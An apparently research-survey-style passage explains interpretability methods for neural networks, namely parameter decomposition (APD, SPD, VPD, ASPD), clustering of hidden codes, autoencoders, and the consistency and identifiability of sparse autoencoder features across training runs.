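Parameter decomposition takes an ordinary trained network and splits its weights into parts whose sum is the original. The splitting itself is trivial. The layer in the worked example with two inputs and two units had a weight table with rows (2, −1) and (1, 1), and here are two ways to divide it:

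| Split | Part reads | Part adds to unit 1 | Part adds to unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By rows | 2x₁ − x₂ | 1 × what it reads | nothing |
| By rows | x₁ + x₂ | nothing | 1 × what it reads |
| By columns | x₁ | 2 × what it reads | 1 × what it reads |
| By columns | x₂ | −1 × what it reads | 1 × what it reads |

Both splits are exact, as are infinitely many others, so choosing between them requires data. If every input is a multiple of (1, 2) or (1, −1), the row split needs only one part at a time, because the other part outputs zero, while the column split always needs both. The column split needs only one part, and the row split needs both, when every input has just one non-zero entry.

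Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced this approach as Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). They treat all the weights of a network as one long vector and look for a set of vectors that add up to it. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single mechanism, one vector in the space of weights should implement it, even if the mechanism is spread over many neurons in several layers. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network uses the fact. If this is right, Ramsey and colleagues had trouble finding one sentence among the weights of their small network partly because they looked at the weights one by one.

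APD aims to split a network's weights into simple parts that sum to the original weights, with each input needing as few parts as possible. A part is simple if it spans few layers and few directions. During training, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters for an input, runs the network with only the top few parts, and adjusts those parts until they reproduce the original output. APD recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, including the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues.

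It was impractical beyond that. Every part is as large as the whole network, so 1,000 parts take 1,000 times the memory. Users have to set the number of active parts in advance, within a narrow range, and gradients are often poor estimates of what removing a part would do. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems. Its parts are *rank-one* matrices, like those in the table above. Each part reads one direction V in the layer's input x and writes one direction U to its output, adding U(V·x). There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

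SPD also tests parts by removing them, wholly or partly, instead of using gradient estimates. A small auxiliary network assigns each part a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1 on each input. SPD then multiplies the part by a random number between g and 1, and trains the parts so that the output stays the same. A part therefore stays at full strength when g = 1 and can have any strength from zero to full when g = 0. A penalty on g pushes it towards 0 for as many parts as possible.

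APD and SPD both keep the biases together as one extra part that is active on every input, although in principle either method could split them like any other weights.

### Why the removals are adversarial

SPD recovered the right mechanisms in toy models, including two that APD struggled with. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model, with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It has four requirements:

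- The parts add up to the original weights. A leftover part, Δ, makes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
- Each input needs as few parts as possible.
- Removing any subset of the unneeded parts, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is simple. Being rank-one is not enough for this, because two unrelated parts that share a read or write direction can merge into one that is still rank-one. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of positions where a part is needed.

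The last penalty is proportional to n·log₂(1 + n) for a part that is fully needed at n positions in the text. A merged part needed at 15 positions has a penalty of 60 units, whereas two separate parts needed at 7 and 8 of those positions have a penalty of 46.4 in total, so this term favors splitting the merged part.

The third requirement is much stricter than a test that removes all the apparently unneeded parts at once. That test would miss two parts that cancel out, such as one that raises a token's score by 5 and another that lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing just one shifts it by 5, which shows that both parts are in use.

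Without the rule that the parts an input doesn't need must be harmless at any strength, a decomposition could look perfect but be worthless. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that invents a separate part for every training input, built to give the right output on that input alone, and adds one more part so that they all sum to the network's weights. Each input then needs only one part to get the right answer, but the parts amount to a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works. The rule excludes this decomposition because the other parts would interfere with the output.

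About 9,800 parts are unneeded on a typical input to the language model, which gives roughly 2^9,800 subsets, too many to check, even if each part is either present or absent. SPD sampled removals at random, but random errors tend to cancel. With 100 pairs like the one above, random strengths would typically shift the score by about 20, while the worst choice would shift it by 500. VPD therefore requires the parts to withstand both random removals and especially harmful ones, which it searches for by adjusting the strengths step by step in whichever direction increases the error.

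### The parts of a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They left out the embedding table and split the remaining 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million weights, into parts. They allowed for 38,912 parts, but training used only 9,972. At each position in a text, the model needs 205 of these on average, or 2.1 per cent.

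The table shows how well the parts, without Δ, reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of training compute the original model had used when its loss was as high as that of the reproduction.

| Parts in use | Loss (nats per token) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
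| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row matters most for a reader who hopes to ignore the unneeded parts. A loss of 2.94 is not bad, but it is typical of a much less trained model. The adversarial results are worse. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 (identical probabilities give 0). After 160 steps it was 25, so removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded parts wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness would be too much to ask, since a search can exploit faint noise from otherwise idle circuits, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

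Many of the parts are easy to interpret all the same, including those in the attention layers. An attention layer has several *heads*, each of which compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from every earlier one to decide where to draw information from. Analysts usually study one head at a time. A part of the query matrix or the key matrix can extend over all the heads, however, and in this model most do. Leaving aside a rotation that encodes distance, one head's score between positions t and s is a sum over pairs of query and key parts:

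Σ (V_q·x_t)(U_q·U_k)(V_k·x_s).

The first factor measures how strongly the current position activates the query part, and the last measures how strongly the earlier position activates the key part. The middle factor is a fixed number for each pair of query and key parts, computed from the weights.

Like most language models, this one has a head that mainly attends to the previous token, head 1 in the second layer (layer 1, counting from zero). But the behaviour comes from query part 316 and key part 329, which have weight in several heads and are needed on nearly every token. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query part 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had shown it. Removing any other query part in the layer had no distinguishable effect. Query part 316 also pairs with a key part for punctuation and line breaks, and together they direct attention to the most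 recent boundary in the text.

Query part 308 is more specialised. It responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but its causal importance is zero on most of them. It matters mainly after "it", "there" or "here", because the key parts it pairs with respond to those words. Its activation alone would suggest the label "linking verbs", whereas its causal importance suggests "it is" and "there is". Even that label makes the part seem more precise than it is, because the pairing often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

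### A pronoun, a bracket and an emoticon

Bushnaq and colleagues traced a computation from input to output by searching for the parts that a single prediction depends on. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The search kept 150 parts, counting a part once for each position where it is needed. The strongest route carries information about femaleness from "princess" through the first MLP, then through attention in the last layer to the position of "lost". Without the attention part at the end of this route, the model's top prediction becomes "his". The second route starts at the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

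A search that did not test adversarial removals kept six parts, which almost exactly match the strongest ones in these two routes. Running those six alone gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the whole model does. They also work for "The lady lost". The other 144 parts still matter, because choosing their strengths adversarially takes the probability below 0.0005. The 150-part version keeps it at 0.443, which is still below the original. The six parts are therefore enough to produce the word, but they don't fully explain how the model produces it. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the work that finds circuits by masking, and Drori's objection to the weight-sparse circuits is similar.

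When "prince" replaced "princess", 95 of the 150 parts stayed in use at the same positions, but the femaleness route disappeared. The six-part circuit for "his" also outputs "his" on the princess sentence. Male pronouns therefore seem to be the default, which the femaleness route overrides.

The second case is "< u , v", after which the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. This search kept 158 parts. Removing the two MLP parts that contribute most lowers the probability to 0.046, and much of the lost probability shifts to other closing marks such as ")". The model then still has the information that something is open, but not which mark opened it. Attention in layer 1 brings information about the open bracket forward, which helps activate a query in layer 2 that specifically matches opening brackets.

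If a part does what its label suggests, editing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a part that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

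For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a small add-on to the same matrix (a LoRA adapter) to do the same job. With 10 training examples, the adapter disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it did better than the manual edit on both. They call the emoticon task cherry-picked because they chose it after noticing that the model seemed to have a few parts used only for emoticons. But the adapter also benefited from the decomposition, since they found its training examples by looking for places where the emoticon part was important.

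### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders replace an MLP with a new, usually wider network, while VPD keeps the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the two by replacing all four MLPs in the model at once.

When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting those parts. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's output separately. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both methods on the same objectives, VPD's overall lead disappeared, although its performance depended less than the transcoders' on being tested with the training objective.

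VPD's parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents on *intruder detection*, a test of interpretability, after importances below 0.1 were discarded. In this test, a language model is given several texts that activate a part and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out.

VPD and transcoders differed most clearly in splitting, the tendency of larger dictionaries to replace a broad latent with several narrow ones. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts (by a slightly stricter count than the one above) even as the number available rose eightfold, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. One would expect VPD's count to stay steady under the rule about removals, because narrow duplicates of a part would add up to too large an output whenever they were all switched on.

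### One matrix, many decompositions

Even when the number of parts is stable, a second run may not find the same ones. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) cites a comparison of two VPD runs from different random starts. When each part was matched with its closest counterpart in the other run, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.51 for read directions, where 1 means identical. Unrelated directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to 0, so the runs partly agree, but a good deal depends on the start.

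Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that this kind of ambiguity can't be resolved from the weights alone, because a matrix has many decompositions and nothing in it shows which one the network uses. VPD does use data to choose, but its evidence comes from the model's final output, which may be dozens of layers away. Their alternative, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), learns the parts together with a sparse dictionary of the activations. Each dictionary entry also determines whether one part is active, and the active parts have to reproduce the output of their own matrix.

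They compared the methods on a single matrix from each of three models. In their version of intruder detection, a random choice scores 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a parameter decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

In the two larger models, VPD's parts were therefore barely easier to tell apart than random ones, if at all. Editing the weights gave a similar result. When Cao and colleagues removed parts from the Qwen matrix to change one activation feature, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed randomly chosen parts. For VPD, the figure was 0.9.

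These are Cao and colleagues' own runs of a competing method, and a single matrix deep inside a large model is a hard case for a method that learns from the final output. But people would most like to use it on large models. ASPD also drops the requirements that the parts sum to the weights and survive arbitrary removals, which had mixed or harmful effects in Cao and colleagues' tests. Without those requirements, ASPD has less protection against a set of parts that imitates the matrix without matching how the network uses it. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework, so the distinction between decomposing weights and decomposing activations is less sharp in ASPD than in VPD.

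Linking the two spaces makes it possible to explain a feature through the weights it interacts with. In one MLP of GPT-2 small, features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox interact strongly with a part of the first matrix that is active in similar contexts. That part interacts with a part of the second matrix that writes to features for news, papers and tabloids. The MLP seems to use features for particular broadcasters to activate features for news in general.

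### Decomposing only what one needs

VPD's largest complete decomposition covers 28 million weights, and the larger DeepSeek V4 model has over 50,000 times as many parameters. Vigouroux and Sharkey suggest decomposing only the mechanisms that handle a chosen set of inputs. Their targeted version of VPD trains on those inputs together with ordinary text. A catch-all component holds every mechanism that the chosen inputs never use, and it doesn't need to be split. The ordinary text is meant to keep the parts from having arbitrary effects elsewhere. Without it, every part they found disturbed unrelated text.

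After tests on toy models and on two short prompts, they applied the method to CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer model. This run took about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. A model made from those parts alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS (a KL divergence of about 0.6) but failed on everything else. On English text, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

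Vigouroux and Sharkey then moved to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. They targeted two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 parts. Removing the parts specific to one line erased that line's completion with almost no effect on other text. They also swapped the write directions within two pairs of parts, one pair in an attention layer and one in an MLP. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The swap is better evidence than the removals because the parts were not trained for it, but they tried it on only these two pairs.

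Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that two memorised abbreviations are an easy target. Targeting knowledge that a network can express in many ways would require a much broader set of inputs. The method can also miss a mechanism when another one does the same job, because the catch-all component can absorb the redundant mechanism. The parts describe only the region of activation space that the chosen inputs cover.

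A decomposition gives each part a read direction, a write direction and a record of where it matters, but no label. People or language models still have to look at examples and decide what they have in common. In the four-layer model, the automated labels did not show that two query parts respond mainly to the tokens just after the start of a text. Bushnaq and colleagues also struggled to interpret one of the attention parts in the bracket circuit. It is active on short passages that seem to run from an opening mark to the matching closing mark, but they could not tell from the examples which marks.

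## What structure can be found in a code space without labels?

Swapping two units in a layer doesn't change the distance between any two codes. Anyone with the activations can calculate these distances and look for groups, curves and recurring directions among the codes without knowing what any unit does. This reveals some structure that is hard to see in the weights. But people often use their knowledge of the inputs earlier in the analysis than is apparent from the finished picture.

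### Trees of sounds and words

NETtalk is a network that learned to pronounce English. It receives seven letters at a time and outputs the sound of the middle one. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a version with 80 hidden units on 1,000 common words until it was 95 per cent correct. They then averaged the hidden activations for each of 79 letter-sound pairs, such as "c" with its hard sound. This gave them 79 points in an 80-dimensional code space.

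Sejnowski and Rosenberg sorted the points with *hierarchical clustering*, which starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. They defined the distance between two groups as the largest distance between a point in one and a point in the other. For example, with the points A (0, 0), B (1, 0), C (5, 0) and D (5, 2), A and B merge first, at distance 1, then C and D merge at distance 2, and the two pairs merge at 5.39, the distance from A to D. The record of merges is a tree, but the procedure produces a tree from random points too, so the interesting part is which items end up together.

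In NETtalk's tree, vowels and consonants separated completely. Among the vowels, the next most important division was by letter, while the consonants grouped more by how similar they sounded. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. The learned weights were completely different, and no unit in one network could be matched to a unit with the same function in another, but the trees differed only in some details.

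However, Sejnowski and Rosenberg needed to know the correct sound of each letter to calculate the averages, and they had used the same information to train the network. The output code also had units for height and stress to describe vowels, and units for categories such as "stop" and "nasal" to describe consonants. The tree therefore shows that the hidden layer kept a distinction that the desired outputs already contained.

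Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a network to predict the next word, a task with no such categories in its outputs. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words and joined them without breaks. Each word had its own input unit, so the input did not encode which words were alike. The network had 150 hidden units and another 150 units that held a copy of the previous hidden activations.

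Elman averaged the hidden activations for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the 29 averages into a tree. The tree had one main branch for verbs and another for nouns. The verbs split by whether they required an object, allowed one or took none. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. The inanimate nouns included groups for breakable things and food.

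Elman named the branches of the tree, which was built from distances. Like Hinton, he had built the categories into the data. He also pointed out that the network had no access to what the categories meant. "Bread" followed "eat" in its training data, but nothing there connected either word to food.

In a footnote, Elman reports a warning from Tony Plate that averaging could have produced the clusters without learning. A hidden code depends on the preceding words as well as the current one. "Bread" and "cookie" follow the same verbs, so their average codes would be close together even if the network had learned nothing about either word. Plate suggested clustering individual occurrences and checking whether those of the same word lie closest together.

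The same problem affects Elman's best-known test. He replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the new sentences through the trained network without further learning. The average code for "zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held. But the input unit for "zog" had never been on during training, so the error could not have shaped its weights. The position of "zog" must have come from the words before it. Training had shaped how the network carried those words forward, so the result still reflects what the network learned, but it doesn't show a learned code for "zog".

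### Maps with two coordinates

An autoencoder needs no categories in its outputs either, since its target is its own input. In *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (2006), Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov built one whose code had only two numbers, so each input became a point on a plane. For images of handwritten digits, the encoder went from 784 pixels through layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 units to the two code units. The decoder had the same layers in reverse.

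Ordinary training from random weights worked poorly on such a deep autoencoder. Hinton and Salakhutdinov therefore first trained the layers in pairs, with each layer learning to model the activations of the layer below. They stacked the trained layers into an encoder, used the same weights in reverse as a decoder, and then trained the whole network to reduce its reconstruction error.

In the published map, each point's colour shows which digit the image depicts, and the ten digits occupy fairly distinct regions. The digits overlap much more on a map made with principal component analysis, which finds the flat projection that preserves the most variance. Hinton and Salakhutdinov made a similar map of news stories, using only how often 2,000 common word stems occurred in each story, and coloured it by topic.

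Training never used the digit classes or the topics, so the colours had no effect on where the points lie. Without the colours, a reader would still see clumps and gaps, but would have to look at the images to learn that one clump consists of sevens or that a larger one contains two different digits. Training on the data therefore produces the clumps, and people then use the labels to divide the map into ten named regions. As with word embeddings, the axes have no meaning of their own, because the decoder could undo any rotation of the map.

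### A dictionary of directions

A map with two coordinates has to crowd everything the network represents into one plane. Sparse autoencoders do the opposite and describe each activation with a few entries from a long list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs on activations from small language models. For an activation x, the encoder computes a code c, and the decoder rebuilds x from it:

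c = ReLU(Mx + b)
x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

Each row of M is a direction f in the model's code space, and the rows together form the dictionary. Each latent has one direction and one entry in c, which is zero unless the latent is active. (Many later SAEs have separate weights for the encoder and the decoder.) Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which penalises using many latents or large values, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose x = (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild x exactly with values 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7α. The third direction alone rebuilds x with the value 5, for a penalty of 5α. So the penalty is smaller when the dictionary has directions along which the data often lie. Cunningham and colleagues keep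 every direction at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could double the length of each f, halve the values in c, and reduce the penalty without becoming sparser.

The penalty also makes active values too small. If the third latent alone rebuilds x, the loss is (5 − c)² + αc, which is lowest at c = 5 − α/2. *TopK* SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the k largest entries of the code and setting the rest to zero.

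Neither term depends on whether a person can make sense of a latent, and the sparsity term can even favour latents that are harder to interpret. For example, a model might represent "red" and "square" in directions at right angles, with both often occurring together at strength 1. Two separate latents add 2α to the penalty for a red square, while a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions adds only 1.41α. If red squares are common enough, the penalty favours a latent just for them, although a person would probably prefer the two simpler ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, accordingly treats reconstruction and the recovery of a particular structure as separate outcomes.

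Researchers add labels after training. Cunningham and colleagues gave a language model samples of text on which a latent was active and had it write a description. Some latents are simple to describe. One was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the score that the model under study gave to a following "s". Counting tokens was enough to find that pattern. When a latent is active on many different words, describing what they have in common takes more judgement.

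### Circles and curves

An SAE represents everything as a sum of directions, but some structure doesn't lie along any one direction. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in order, and the months around another. With Monday as day 0, an ideal version of the first circle would put day n at

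(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)).

No single direction can cleanly separate the seven days. A reading along the Monday direction is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it gives a day's distance from Monday but not whether the day falls before or after it. A second coordinate distinguishes the two sides. The two coordinates also make arithmetic simple, since moving forward two days is the same rotation from every starting point.

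Engels and colleagues looked for such shapes by grouping SAE latents with similar directions. They rebuilt activations from one group at a time and projected the results onto a few dimensions. They also defined a test for whether a shape can be split into simpler features that are independent or that don't occur together. These steps didn't require the names of the days, which they used only to colour the points and show that the days follow calendar order around the circle. They then changed positions on the circle in two larger models, which affected the models' answers to questions such as what day comes two days after Monday.

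Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions without closing into a loop. (A *manifold* is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape of this kind.) A series of sparse features covers the curve, each active on one stretch of it.

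Different dictionaries can cover the same shape with different latents. A circle has no natural starting point, so one dictionary might cover it with four latents centred at twelve, three, six and nine o'clock, and another with four latents halfway between those. Both could describe the circle equally well without sharing any latents.

### Can data alone choose the axes?

This is a small case of a general problem. Researchers had long hoped to train networks to learn a *disentangled* code, which has one coordinate for each independent cause of variation in the data, such as the size, colour and position of an object. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proved that networks cannot learn such a code from data alone without further assumptions.

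The core of the proof needs only two factors. Suppose that images arise from size z₁ and brightness z₂ through some function, x = g(z₁, z₂), and that both factors are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so it looks the same from every angle. Now turn the axes by 45°:

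u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the new coordinates have the same density as the old ones and are also independent. A second function g* turns u back into z and then applies g, so g*(u) = g(z) = x for every image.

We now have two complete accounts of the data. Both produce the same images with the same probabilities, so we can't use images to choose between them, however many we have. But the coordinates in the first account are size and brightness, while each coordinate in the second is a mixture of both. Rotating the coordinates by any other angle gives another account.

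Replacing the bell curves with another smooth distribution doesn't help if g can be any function, because one can stretch each factor separately until it follows a bell curve, rotate the stretched factors, and then undo the stretching.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

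The theorem doesn't rule out recovering the factors under stronger assumptions, such as that g is linear and at most one factor follows a bell curve. For example, if two independent factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, their values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45° gives a diamond, in which the rotated coordinate u₂ must be 0 when u₁ is at its largest. The rotated coordinates are therefore not independent, so requiring independence fixes the axes, apart from their order, sign and scale. Independent component analysis is based on this principle. When g is not linear, extra information such as the time or class of each example can help, but a class is already a kind of label.

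### What sparsity adds

SAEs rely on a different assumption, that each activation is a sum of only a few directions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the classical condition for a fixed dictionary. The dictionary's *spark* is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them cancels to zero. If the spark is greater than 2m, no two codes with at most m active entries produce the same activation. If two did, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2m directions that cancels to zero, which the spark rules out.

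Sparse codes are not always unique in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, whose five directions lie in a plane. Any two of the directions are independent, but any three are dependent, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active feature are therefore unique, but codes with two may not be. For example, features 1 and 3 together could look exactly like a weak feature 2.

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to learned dictionaries. If two dictionaries meet the uniqueness condition and both exactly rebuild a sufficiently varied set of activations, with no more than k active entries for each activation, then they are the same apart from order and scale. For 16 directions and three active entries, the set in the theorem contains 940,800 codes, and for a realistic dictionary no dataset could supply it. In practice, however, a much smaller sample can be enough to approximate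 the true directions. With 16 known directions in eight dimensions and 50,000 samples, a TopK SAE found directions with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, while an SAE with the usual sparsity penalty reached 0.63.

Real SAEs also leave a reconstruction error, so a guarantee that exact codes are unique is not enough. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, used dictionaries of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active entries per code. If those directions were placed at random, any 768 of them would be independent, and the spark would be far above the 80 that uniqueness requires. Two different codes then couldn't give exactly the same activation, but they could give nearly the same one, and an SAE that tolerates some error may produce either.

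Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every accurate encoder has an equally accurate rival that uses different latents on some inputs. Two runs could therefore learn identical dictionaries and still describe the same sentence differently. They also prove a positive result. Let D be the dictionary, with one direction per column, so that Dz is the activation rebuilt from a code z. The requirement is that

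(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ. In words, the dictionary must roughly preserve the length of a code. It is enough for this to hold for codes whose active entries come from any two combinations that occur in the data. The difference between two such codes then can't shrink to almost nothing, so different codes give clearly different activations. If the latents also occur in varied enough combinations, two SAEs with low error must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes.

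They tested four designs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, training each one from several seeds. The last column of the table gives the number of latents active in both runs, after matching, divided by the number active in either.

| Design | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| TopK with negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
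| The same, with a penalty for distorting lengths | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| The same, with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two standard TopK SAEs agree on about 23 of the 40 latents they use for a token, even though their dictionaries look fairly similar. Allowing negative values raised this to about 31. The length penalty improved the property that the theorem needs but made the codes less consistent. The five-step encoder had the lowest error and the least agreement, although it was almost perfectly consistent (an overlap of 0.997) on artificial data built from independent random directions. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle for this design is that training can reach different solutions, not that the encoder lacks capacity.

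### Same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how many latents recur when only the random initialization changes. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They then paired the latents across the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. This threshold allows an angle of up to 46°, while unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular.

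Two SAEs trained on the Pythia model shared 42 per cent of their latents. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When nine SAEs trained on Pythia were compared, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of the unshared latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent paired with it in the second SAE responded to fragments inside longer words.

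Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, also found less agreement in larger models, using a similar matching rule and much shorter training. On one standard text collection, two seeds shared 54 per cent of latents for GPT-2 but only 11 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The team had expected SAEs to agree more when trained on text written by the model itself. These SAEs did agree more than those trained on collections of instructions, but usually slightly less than those trained on ordinary web text.

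Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and arguing that researchers should treat consistency as a standard measure of quality. Their result only partly conflicts with the lower figures, because an average of 0.80 still allows for a large minority of poor matches. They also tuned each kind of SAE for consistency and used a dictionary half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more. When a language model labelled both latents in a pair and rated the labels' similarity from 1 to 10, the closest pairs averaged 8.28 and the most distant 1.71.

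Common latents are more consistent than rare ones. In the same experiment, the average similarity rose from 0.51 for latents active on at most 2.4 tokens in a million to 0.96 for the most frequent.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the largest study of seeds, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent returned across runs. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, returning in at least 95 per cent of runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, returning in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent.

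The type of SAE mattered as well. These are their results for SAEs with similar numbers of active latents:

| SAE | Share of variance rebuilt | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Hierarchical TopK (trained for several values of k at once) | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

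Here the older design with a sparsity penalty is the most consistent and has the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found it more consistent than TopK, whereas Song and colleagues found the reverse. The results may differ partly because many latents in Song and colleagues' penalised SAEs were hardly ever active, which pulled down the average consistency.

### What the unstable latents have in common

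The unstable latents, those that don't return, might be noise. They are active less often, tend to respond to surface details such as parts of words and punctuation, and removing them does little damage. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for their lower frequency, and the stable ones still mattered far more for the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

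The individual unstable latents do not recur from run to run, but those from different runs lie in much the same region of the code space. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents and used them to approximate the unstable latents of another SAE. The approximation was almost as good as one using the second SAE's own main directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues then built an artificial case in which the cause of instability was known. It had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them pointing in general directions and 20 crowded into a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to reach every point in it, so an SAE has many ways to divide the plane up. One would expect the same for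 the circle of weekdays. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an argument by Bhalla and colleagues (2026) that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid sets of latents, which would make differences between seeds unsurprising. They don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

In a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any latents were stable, so the agreement between seeds depends on what the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear across runs, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. This makes the list of latents more repeatable but doesn't show that they are the right units.

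Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for units that would be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same activations. Some latents from the larger dictionaries improved the reconstruction when added to a smaller one, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others came from splitting latents that the smaller dictionary already had.

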